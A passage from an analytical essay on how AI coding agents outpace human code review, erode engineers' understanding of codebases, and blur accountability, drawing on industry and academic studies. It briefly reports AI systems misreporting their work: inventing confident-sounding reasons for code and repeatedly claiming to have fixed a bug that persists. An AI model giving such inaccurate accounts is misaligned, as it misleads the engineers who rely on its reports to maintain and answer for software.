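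The reply is persuasive, but it overstates how well companies understood their code in the past. They have long run old programs whose programmers had left. AI could make it normal for nobody to understand new code either. A large company might cope with a few such systems, because it can assign engineers to study them one at a time. It would struggle if nobody understood most of its recent code.

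### Asking AI to explain the code

Engineers can also now ask an AI to explain the code. A current model can read a codebase in minutes and describe what each part does, but explaining why the code was written that way is harder if nobody recorded the reasons. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that an AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason" instead of reporting that the reason is unknown. Teams could reduce this risk by saving their instructions to agents and the agents' notes, which would preserve at least some of the reasoning.

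Researchers have tested tools meant to make code easier to understand. Alakmeh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI explanations built into a code editor helped people succeed at tasks that required understanding code. Oertel and colleagues describe a test with 16 participants in which a diagram of an agent-built project drew people's attention to the relationships between its parts. Engineers need to know these relationships to predict what a change will break.

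The results are less consistent when people use general coding tools. Asking for explanations was associated with high scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial. But in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six agent users who asked for an explanation of their code scored 0.64 on comprehension, slightly below those who only pasted in the requirements. Some may have asked because they were already confused. Storey worries that a team could generate explanations as easily as code, and mistake having them for understanding the system.

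To keep up at a company where AI has doubled the number of code changes, engineers would need to understand each change in half the time. None of these experiments tested whether AI explanations can make that possible for a large codebase that keeps changing.

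## How much code people can review, and how long a team can keep up

When an agent writes the code, much of what a team learns about it has to come from review. How much the team can learn depends on how fast people read and how many hours they spend reviewing.

### What review does

Code review began as a search for defects. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, traces the practice to a 1976 paper by Fagan at IBM. Fagan's inspections had six stages, including individual preparation and a follow-up, and could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. Reviewers today usually just read the change on screen and comment on specific lines.

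Developers still say they review code mainly to find defects, but much of the benefit comes from spreading knowledge, keeping people aware of their colleagues' work and producing alternative solutions. Bacchelli and Bird found this at Microsoft, where they interviewed and surveyed developers and classified hundreds of review comments for *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*. Fewer of the comments concerned defects than expected. Another study at Microsoft, by Czerwonka and colleagues, concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic.

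*Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* reports that reviewing increased the number of files a developer knew about by 66% to 150%, depending on the project. Knowing about a file is a much lower standard than being able to explain it, but it helps in working out where a fault might be.

These findings only partly support the case for ending human review. If people rarely catch deep bugs, a team may lose little protection by having an AI look for them instead. But an AI reviewer can't learn the codebase for the team, so a team that stops reviewing needs another way to learn its code.

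### How fast people can read code

People find fewer errors when they read faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects several older results on code inspections, including these measurements by Russell. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Lines read per hour | Share of lines in which inspectors found an error | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
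| 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 |

Inspectors found about six errors an hour whether they read slowly or quickly. If that holds generally, reviewers who receive twice as much code and no extra time will catch about as many errors as before, and the number they miss will rise by about the number in the extra code. In another experiment from the same list, the share of lines with a detected error fell by 62% as the speed rose from 50 to 200 lines an hour. The number of errors found per hour still rose somewhat, so the pattern isn't exact.

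Several sources put the limit for careful code review at around 200 lines an hour. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), Kemerer and Paulk analysed 617 programs whose developers had reviewed their own code. Developers who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects, and speed still mattered after the researchers accounted for ability. In one organisation described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers who checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues who inspected it at just over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Some of that difference probably came from having a fresh reader.

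AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives a more generous limit. It describes how Smart Bear, which made the review software, analysed 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. It recommends reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for about an hour at a time, and covering no more than 400 lines in one review. It suggests that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each, so these developers often exceeded the recommended size, unless a few very large changes raised the average. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is reasonable for one change and 1,000 is usually too large.

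These figures come from human-written code and measure how well reviewers find defects rather than how well they understand the program. Someone who finds half the defects while reviewing 200 lines an hour may still be unable to explain the design.

Reviewers' hours are limited too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At 8 hours a week and 200 lines an hour, one person can read about 6,900 lines a month.

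### A company that set out to double its output

A study by He and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on what happens when output outgrows this capacity. It covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that sells software to businesses and employs several hundred engineers and researchers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

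The preferred difference-in-differences estimate is that AI had made developers about 1.5 times as productive by April 2026, measured in pull requests. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at about the same time, and the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. The typical pull request became larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

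| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Lines changed per developer per month | 5,246 | 12,505 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a substantive human review | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Before the mandate, a colleague reading 200 lines an hour would have needed about 6 hours a week to read everything the average developer changed. By April 2026, it would have taken more than 14 hours a week, well above what the typical developer in Newman and colleagues' survey spends on review.

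The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The totals suggest that people were not reviewing less, despite the lower percentages in the table. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Of these, the number with a substantive review rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

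The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, even with access to AI tools, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This supports the premise that human understanding doesn't speed up to match the pace of new code. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so the figures don't prove that they stopped paying attention, but a reviewer who handles more changes probably has less time for each.

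Reviewers seem to have taken AI-written changes seriously when they did review them. After the mandate, these changes drew about 9% more human comments than similar-sized changes that the same developers wrote without AI. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, although they went through no more rounds of revision.

Substantive review slowed when output surged. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests that received substantive review were finished within about 63 hours. That figure rose to 114 hours at its worst and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes skipped substantive review. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

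Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separately stored parts of the codebase) created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. So most of the extra code went into the parts people had had the least time to learn.

### What the flat revert rate can and cannot show

As human review declined, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, because reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while total pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious defects, that share should have risen. He and colleagues take the lower share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

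They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another kind of change. But the same developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so developers who used AI were apparently just busier.

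Less reassuringly, pull requests that fixed bugs increased 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests overall. The company may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or the new code may have contained more bugs. Either explanation fits the data. Part of the increase may also come from AI tools giving fixes clearer titles, which makes them easier to count.

The revert rate also doesn't count faults that a team fixes without reverting the change, which may be easier when an agent can write the fix in minutes. Design problems can take longer to appear than the study lasted.

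Most importantly for accountability, the revert rate measures defects, not how well engineers know the code. If Bacchelli and Bird are right that much of the value of review lies in spreading knowledge, a company could replace human reviewers with AI, keep its revert rate flat and still end up with engineers who know far less about the code. He and colleagues didn't test what the engineers understood.

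### Review in open-source projects

This company was unusually keen on AI, so its figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Open-source projects show a milder version of the same change. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The median amount of code that regular contributors submitted in a quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. At 200 lines an hour, the time needed to read one such contributor's code would have risen from about 10 hours a month to 30.

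Human reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 for changes with signs of AI use (36% of the earlier rate) and 1.82 for other changes (46%). The second group probably also includes a lot of AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace.

Comments per line fell by about half, but much of that fall comes from larger pull requests. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on each one fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. The line counts also include generated files and copies of other projects' code, which reviewers would normally skip.

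The human review rate for changes with no detected AI use held steady at about 80%. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects with more active contributors are given more weight. Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter. Their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, and the share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about half to a fifth by June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose audits of engineers' understanding, treat such figures as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that understanding has fallen.

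In another set of public projects, by contrast, human review of agent-written changes became more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for changes written by people. Developers seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then become more careful. This is a counterexample to the idea that growing AI use always reduces human review.

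It is less clear whether those reviews were independent. The developer who had asked for the change was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. A developer who reads an agent's code carefully may come to understand it, but nobody else on the team does.

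Because their results depended on choices like this, the researchers used 3,100 articles and online discussions by practitioners to build a theory of how AI affects review. According to the theory, AI's effect on software quality depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. The theory is based on opinions and still needs testing, but it would explain why a collection of open-source projects and a company with a mandate to double output moved in different directions.

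### Who carries the load

An early study suggests that experienced developers carry most of the burden of extra code. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines the limited preview of GitHub Copilot that began in June 2021, when the tool mainly suggested code as programmers typed. Copilot officially supported only five programming languages, so the study could compare 1,186 contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects who used those languages with 513 who used others, over the year before and the year after the launch.

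The quarter of contributors who had been most active before Copilot launched reviewed 6.5% more pull requests afterward, while their own commits fell by 19%. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more commits after submission, which the researchers interpret as a sign of technical debt. They couldn't see which individuals used Copilot, so other differences between the language communities may have affected the results.

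That tool was far weaker than current agents, and the division of work may have changed since then. At the company with the doubling target, AI raised output by similar amounts for junior and senior engineers, and by more for managers. Experienced developers there are both reviewing and producing more code.

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers in the summer of 2026 how their work had changed, and also interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a great deal. In the survey, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since the arrival of AI-assisted programming, and 22% said it had become easier. Some of the other changes they reported bear directly on understanding:

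| Change since AI-assisted programming | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Reviewing is less useful for keeping up with the codebase | 43% | 38% |

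The last result isn't statistically significant, so many developers still learn their codebase through review. Also, 71% said they now focus more on high-level matters such as design and intent, which could be an efficient use of their time if AI handles the details well. But one interviewee said colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review", and others described authors who just passed review comments back to an agent.

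Developers who used AI to help them review found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. Most of those who used it still thought it had made their reviews better and faster. People under the heaviest load may be the most likely to adopt such tools, which would hide a benefit, but the result doesn't support the hope that AI assistance has already solved the problem.

The survey's most popular remedy was for authors to review their own work before submitting it. This fits the Cisco study, where reviewers found far fewer defects in changes whose authors had first added explanatory notes. After checking a sample of 300 such reviews, the analysts concluded that the authors had usually caught the errors themselves. Self-review also means that at least one person reads an agent's code before the reviewer does. Newman and colleagues' figures are all self-reported, and only 9% of the developers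 they contacted took part.

### How long a team can keep up: an illustration

A simple model can show how these rates combine. It isn't a forecast, and the numbers in it are invented, though not wildly unrealistic. Suppose that:

- a team starts with L₀ lines of code and understands all of them
- it can absorb a further *a* lines a month
- the codebase grows by *g* lines a month
- the team can answer for the software as long as it understands at least a share θ of the code

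After *t* months the team understands L₀ + *at* lines out of L₀ + *gt*. Setting the understood share equal to θ and solving for time gives:

T = L₀(1 − θ) ÷ (θ*g* − *a*)

This applies only if θ*g* is greater than *a*. Otherwise the understood share never falls below θ.

Suppose a team understands all of a 100,000-line codebase and can absorb another 10,000 lines a month, which is about what one or two engineers could cover at the reading rates above. Set the threshold at understanding half the code. If the codebase grows by 30,000 lines a month, the team reaches that threshold after 10 months, when it understands 200,000 of 400,000 lines. At 100,000 lines a month, this takes 1.25 months. At 20,000 or less, the share never falls below half.

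The time to reach the threshold depends on the gap between two rates, so doubling growth from 25,000 to 50,000 lines a month shortens it from 20 months to just over 3. If the codebase grew by 30,000 lines a month, a team that absorbed 15,000 instead of 10,000 would never reach the threshold, but at 100,000 lines a month the same improvement would delay that point by less than a week.

The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions, one at a time.

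| Assumption | 20,000 lines a month | 30,000 lines a month | 100,000 lines a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Never | 10 months | 1.25 months |
| The team forgets 5% of what it knows each month | 8.5 months | 4.7 months | 1.1 months |
| Code takes 10% longer to understand | 55 months | 8.5 months | 1.2 months |
| Understanding a quarter of the code is enough | Never | Never | 5 months |
| 40% of new code needs no reading | Never | Never | 2.5 months |
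| The team absorbs code twice as fast | Never | Never | 1.7 months |

Forgetting changes the basic model most, because it limits how large a codebase the team can answer for, as well as how fast that codebase can grow. If the team forgets 5% of what it knows each month and learns 10,000 new lines, its knowledge can never exceed 200,000 lines, because at that point it forgets as much as it learns. If staying accountable requires knowing at least half the codebase, the team can't answer for more than 400,000 lines, however slowly the codebase grows.

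Developers stop understanding familiar code when it is rewritten, just as they do when they forget it. At He and colleagues' company, at least 246 active developers changed an average of 12,505 lines each in April 2026. That is about 3 million lines in one month, more than the whole codebase had grown in two years. Some of those lines were deletions or generated files, but a codebase's net growth can still understate how much people have to relearn.

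Greater code complexity has a smaller effect. The 10% in the table shortens 10 months to 8.5. This 10% matches the rough estimate from projects that adopted AI tools, if the time needed to understand code rises in proportion to its complexity.

Good modular design reduces how much of the code people need to know. If each module hides its details behind a small, dependable interface, engineers can work safely on one without reading the others, and knowing a quarter of the code might be enough. The benefit depends on keeping the boundaries intact. An agent that bypasses a shared structure, as some did in SlopCodeBench, can force people to read code they could previously ignore.

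Some code needs little or no reading, such as generated files, temporary tools and repetitive settings. The model's growth rate can exclude this code. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may merge without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Otherwise a busy team may skip review for whatever it has no time to read, and then treat that code as if it didn't need review.

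The model assumes that the team understands all of its code at the start, which is optimistic because few teams fully understand a codebase of any size. At 30,000 lines a month, a team that starts out understanding three-quarters of its code would reach the threshold in 5 months instead of 10. The model also counts each line as either understood or not, and gives a line in the billing system the same weight as one in a settings page. A team that concentrates on the most important code could remain accountable for much longer than the share of all code it understands would suggest.

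The growth rates in the table are not extreme for a team that relies on agents. The OpenAI team that produced a million lines in five months averaged 200,000 a month. If each of its eventual seven members had read different code for 8 hours a week at 200 lines an hour, the team would have covered about a quarter of it. Established companies usually add much less code per engineer each month, so better structure, smaller changes or a few more hours of review are more likely to let them keep up.

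## Who can maintain the code later

A team may not notice that it has fallen behind on reading its code until someone has to change it. That person may not have written or reviewed the code they need to change. One way to test whether AI makes their job harder is to ask a developer to add a feature to AI-assisted code they have never worked on.

### Whether people find AI-assisted code harder to change

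Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance. The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025 and used a Java recipe-finding web application with about 2,500 lines of code.

In the first phase, participants extended the application's search to account for time. They produced 39 working solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended the search again to account for cost, without using AI. Forty worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on code that people had written without AI.

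Borg and colleagues measured how long the second phase took and how productive the participants felt. They also measured test coverage (the share of code lines the tests run) and CodeHealth (a score from 1 to 10 that falls with each sign of poor construction).

| Second-phase result | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min |
| Average CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 |
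| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Average perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for completion time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so a slowdown of about a fifth is possible. The researchers wanted 128 people in this phase but got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants also worked in more than one sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates. The trial is good evidence that AI-assisted code doesn't carry a large maintenance penalty, but it could easily have missed a small one.

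Two-thirds of the people assigned to the second phase never submitted a working solution. If people gave up on AI-assisted code more often than on other code, these dropouts could have hidden evidence that it was harder to maintain. But the researchers invited about three people for each first-phase solution, so roughly a third must have finished in both groups.

The two sets of code also came from different kinds of programmers, because only people who liked working with AI used it in the first phase. The AI users included more Java beginners, which should have made their code worse if anything. After adjusting for skill, Borg and colleagues found that code from habitual AI users led to slightly higher CodeHealth scores in the second phase, by about 0.1 points. Borg works at CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth measure, but completion time doesn't depend on that score.

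### Why complexity can still rise elsewhere

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the rise in complexity in open-source projects that adopted Cursor or coding agents, because most of that rise came from extra code and the typical AI user in the trial didn't write extra code. The median AI-assisted solution added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the median solution without AI. (These figures are from the paper's table, but its text reverses the comparison.) Four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines. One of them added 10,788, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a styling library.

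The AI users also stayed in control of the code. Most used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. One developer with 30 years' experience compared the AI to a knowledgeable but lazy partner who sometimes gave "hacky answers", and said it took experience to spot them.

Poor structure had little time to build up, since the application was small and each solution went through only one more round of changes. Still, there were early signs of it. In the second phase, 55% of the people working on AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of the others. The AI-assisted code tended to have several branches in one function, and the new feature often added another. Functions grew the same way in SlopCodeBench, where agents kept extending their own programs. The functions counted as complex here were still small, because the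 researchers set the threshold at a cyclomatic complexity of only 4. People working on AI-assisted code were also more likely to remove a complex function (20% against 9%).

The trial also left out one of the main advantages of human-written code, which is that in a real team its author is often around to maintain or explain it. Everyone in the second phase worked alone on code that was new to them. The trial therefore tested whether the code itself was harder to change, but it couldn't test whether a team suffers when none of its members has worked through the code.

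### What happens to the flaws that AI introduces

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked flaws in AI-written code after it entered public projects. They collected about 302,600 commits whose records named one of five AI tools, from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, and attributed a warning to the commit only if the warning was new and on a line the commit had changed.

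The commits introduced 484,366 warnings. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, or poor construction that makes code harder to maintain, such as catching every kind of error and ignoring it. Another 6.0% were correctness problems, mostly references to variables that didn't exist, and 4.7% were security risks, such as file paths built from unchecked input. About 91% of commits introduced no warnings, and the rest averaged 17.5 each. A team that ran the same tools before merging could therefore have focused on the small share of changes that produced warnings.

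When Liu and colleagues checked the latest version of each repository, 22.7% of the warnings they could track were still there, about 105,000 in all. The survival rate varied little with age, from 21.3% for warnings less than three months old to 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Developers seem to remove most flaws early and leave the rest, although the older warnings also came from older AI models. A maintainer of one project fixed careless error handling within hours, while a bug that would crash part of another project's program lasted 42 days. An agent added a network request with no time limit to a search tool in December 2024, and it was still in the code in 2026.

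These survival rates are approximate. A warning also disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the file, and some commits came from branches that may never have reached the main codebase. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 14% of the warnings were false alarms and about 15% of the survival results were wrong.

The study's larger limitation is that it has no human baseline. Liu and colleagues left one out because developers often use AI without recording it, so they couldn't reliably identify commits written without it. Earlier research they cite found that code smells in human-written code can also last a long time. The 22.7% therefore doesn't show that AI-written flaws last longer than human-written ones. But if a team doubles its output and introduces and removes flaws at the same rates as before, it still ends up with twice as many flaws.

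### Stability and the cost of debt

More flaws or less understanding should eventually cause more releases to fail. DORA, a research group at Google, conducts the longest-running survey on this subject. Its 2024 survey linked a 25% increase in AI use to a 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery, and also found that delivery had slowed. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that AI now speeds up delivery but still makes it less stable. DORA attributes this to teams adapting for speed while the systems around them, such as testing, haven't caught up.

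The 2025 DORA survey had nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, quotes the survey's main estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report greater effectiveness and better organisational performance, but also more instability. Because the estimate compares questionnaire answers, it can't rule out other explanations. For instance, teams under pressure to release quickly may both use more AI and break more things.

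These results are also becoming outdated. Technology journalist Jennifer Riggins points out in an interview (Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*) that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never used an AI agent. She also says Google will no longer run the survey, so there may be no comparable figures for the period when agents became common.

Most of the newer data comes from companies that sell tools to software teams, and their findings conflict. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) describes rising volume and falling quality at every stage after the code is written, with the gap between the two widening as teams use more AI. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests, examined more than 22 million runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter,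 reports that success rates on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing failures there sooner, but most teams were still not shipping faster. Teams may have learned to manage AI-written code during 2026, but CircleCI's figures mainly cover faults that automated checks catch. An engineer's poor understanding of the code matters most for the faults those checks miss.

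InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers an October 2026 survey that addresses the later work more directly. According to the survey, coding agents have moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools and so benefits if companies believe this. The result is plausible and fits the rise in bug fixes at the company that set out to double its output, but it is weak evidence by itself.

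In *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025) predict a brief gain followed by a longer loss. They draw on interviews with developers and managers, the trade press and an economic model. In the model, technical debt eventually outweighs the early improvement in performance unless teams make repaying it part of their everyday work. The article gives this result in one sentence, without the equations or assumptions, so readers can't tell how soon the loss would arrive or how fast agents would have to repay debt to prevent it.

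The interviews explain the mechanism better. One senior developer described a cycle in which nobody fixes the technical debt, the debt causes emergencies, and the emergencies leave no time to fix it. Anderson and colleagues consider AI riskiest when inexperienced developers use it on old systems, and fairly safe for prototypes that a team expects to revise heavily. Some of the evidence is out of date. For example, one engineer complained that AI can't see the rest of the codebase, but current agents can search and read it. The disasters in the article also predate heavy use of AI. Southwest Airlines' 2022 scheduling failure, which grounded more than 16,900 flights and cost over $750 million, shows how expensive debt can become even when people wrote all the code.

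DORA's May 2026 report on the financial returns from AI describes almost the opposite pattern, in which productivity dips for one to three months and then climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Both patterns could be right if a team first loses time learning the tools, then speeds up, and years later slows down because of technical debt. The Cursor and agent studies followed projects for only about six months, too short to detect that later slowdown.

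### Whether agents can do the maintenance

All of this matters less if agents can maintain the code themselves. They already do some maintenance. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI-written commits removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a net reduction of about 7,000. That may overstate the cleanup, because the researchers counted a smell as fixed even when a commit just deleted the code that contained it. For the more dangerous problems, the commits added more than they fixed, including correctness problems and about 1.5 times as many security risks.

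Borg and colleagues' first phase had similarly mixed results. The original search function contained several separate blocks of nested logic, and 72% of the AI users untangled it, compared with 46% of those working without AI. AI users were also more likely to simplify an overly complex function (54% against 35%), but less likely to simplify one enough to clear the warning (18% against 32%). Participants weren't randomly assigned to use AI in this phase, and those who used it had 2024 assistants.

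SWE-Milestone and an experiment by Pan and colleagues both found that newer agents succeed less often when they build on their own earlier code. Both mainly tested whether agents could keep adding to a program, but a maintainer also has to diagnose faults from users' vague complaints and decide which old behaviour is safe to remove.

Agents have done better at migrations, which move software to a new language or platform, as in the Bun rewrite and the Linux port of Paint.NET. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and the work splits into many similar pieces. Fixing a design that was wrong from the start has neither advantage. Companies also hope to use AI on systems whose programmers left long ago. Anderson and colleagues report that in 2025 Morgan Stanley was experimenting with its own AI tool for old code because it had found that general models couldn't translate that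 code well enough. Few people understand such systems, so a company that lets agents maintain them has little knowledge to lose.

In *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, Ayende argues that software meant to last for decades needs good architecture even more when agents work on it. An agent can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and a person can keep only so much in mind, so clear boundaries between components help both. The evidence that they help agents is weak, since Trivedi and Schmitt found that agents completed as many tasks in messy code as in clean code. The benefit to people is easier to defend, because a programmer who knows how the components fit together can judge whether a change makes sense without reading the whole system.

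A reader's comment on Ayende's post describes what can happen without that knowledge. The AI repeatedly reports that it has found and fixed a problem, but the problem remains, and by then the code is too large and complex for the person to help. Better models should get stuck less often, but people will probably also give them larger systems to work on.

### Cheap repairs or dependence

Programmers have avoided technical debt because rewriting a tangled module might take weeks. If agents keep improving, one might be able to do it overnight for a few dollars. A team could then reasonably accept clumsy code today and have an agent clean it up when it causes problems. Waiting might even be sensible, since next year's agent would probably do the job better.

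Even if agents make clean-ups easy, some kinds of debt would remain. An agent can merge four copies of a sorting function, but it can't recover the reason for a 40-item order limit if nobody wrote it down. Each clean-up also changes code that somebody on the team may have known, so the same commit could reduce technical debt and increase cognitive debt.

Alternatively, the team may come to depend on agents for a system it can no longer repair itself. At Anthropic, the number of code changes merged per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to figures quoted in Coelho's interview. Spending five minutes on each change would take more than 300 people working full-time. A company working at that pace can't plan on people taking over from the agents in an emergency, except in parts of the system it has deliberately kept small and familiar.

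Dependence on a tool isn't always a problem. Programmers can rely on compilers, and almost never repair the machine code they produce, because a compiler follows fixed rules and starts from source code that a person can read and correct. But an agent starts from a short request and makes many decisions that the request doesn't mention. Unless the team records those decisions, the code is the only complete account of what the software does, and people would have to work from it if the agents failed.

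Whether agents save a team repair time depends on how often they fail. If lost understanding turns a ten-minute fix into four hours of work, as one practitioner estimated, agents would have to fix about 96% of faults without help before the team spent less time on repairs overall. If they fixed 90 out of 100, the team would spend 40 hours on the other ten, compared with about 17 hours for all 100 before. If they fixed 99, the team would spend only four hours, but the one remaining fault would keep the system broken for four hours instead of ten minutes. Agents can therefore greatly reduce the average time a team spends on each fault while making the worst failures last longer.

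Average costs therefore can't show which of the two outcomes a team is heading for. Other measurements could:

| Measurement | If debt is cheap to repay | If the team has become dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a typical change made with agents | Stays level or falls | May also stay level or fall |
| Time people need for a similar change without agents | Stays near its earlier level | Keeps rising |
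| Time to fix faults that defeat the agents | About the same as before | Much longer than before |
| Effect of an agent's clean-up | Later changes get easier for people too | Later changes get easier only for agents |

Researchers could collect some of this evidence by repeating Borg and colleagues' second phase on large codebases that agents have maintained for a year or more. Half the participants would make each change with agents and half without. Some participants would come from the team that owns the code. Comparing these codebases with similar ones written mostly by people would provide the baseline that Liu and colleagues lacked.

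Companies could find out sooner whether their teams depend on AI agents by studying outages at AI providers. An outage takes agents away from many teams at once, for reasons unrelated to the state of their code. If teams with mostly agent-written code then take much longer than others to fix comparable faults, they have become dependent on the agents. A company can also test this deliberately by giving engineers a realistic fault in a copy of the system, switching off the agents and timing the repair.

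## Who answers for code that no one has read

Being accountable for software means being able to explain it, being able to change it safely, and bearing the consequences when it fails. A company can always name someone as responsible for its software, even if agents wrote all of it, but that person may meet only the last condition. When programmers wrote and reviewed code themselves, the same small group could usually meet all three.

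### How the conditions come apart

Suppose an engineer at an online bank approves an agent's change to the code for overdraft fees. The description looks sensible and the tests pass, so she only skims the code. Four months later, the bank discovers that it has been charging some customers twice.

When managers want an explanation, the person who approved the change can tell them when she approved it and which tests it passed, but not why the code counts two payments on the same day as two overdrafts. An AI agent could probably find the faulty line in minutes, but not the reason for it if nobody wrote one down. Her managers will also have more questions, and if she is only relaying an AI's summary, she will have to go back to the AI for each answer.

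She can still revert a change or shut down a service without understanding it. But after four months other code may depend on the change, so reverting it could cause new faults. LeadDev's *We're on call for code nobody wrote* (2026) describes an engineer in much the same position, whose pager goes off because of code that an agent generated months ago and nobody on the team has read. It advises teams to stop trying to make people understand every line, and to design systems so that one failure can't bring down everything around it. This mainly helps engineers stop a fault, and does less to help them correct it.

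Consequences are the easiest part to assign. The records show who approved the change, and the bank can discipline her whether or not she had a fair chance of spotting the fault. The prospect of blame may also make reviewers more careful beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

But people can only check more if they have time. Suppose she approves 300 agent changes a month, each with 61 lines, the median at the company that set out to double its output. At 200 lines an hour, one change takes about 18 minutes to read. If she spends 8 hours a week on review, she has about 7 minutes per change, or enough time in total to read roughly 115 of the 300 properly. Even if only one change in 1,000 causes a serious failure, her name will be on the approvals for three or four of those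 a year. Harsher penalties wouldn't give her more time, though they might make her refuse more changes, if the bank lets her.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for people who take the blame for an automated system they could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

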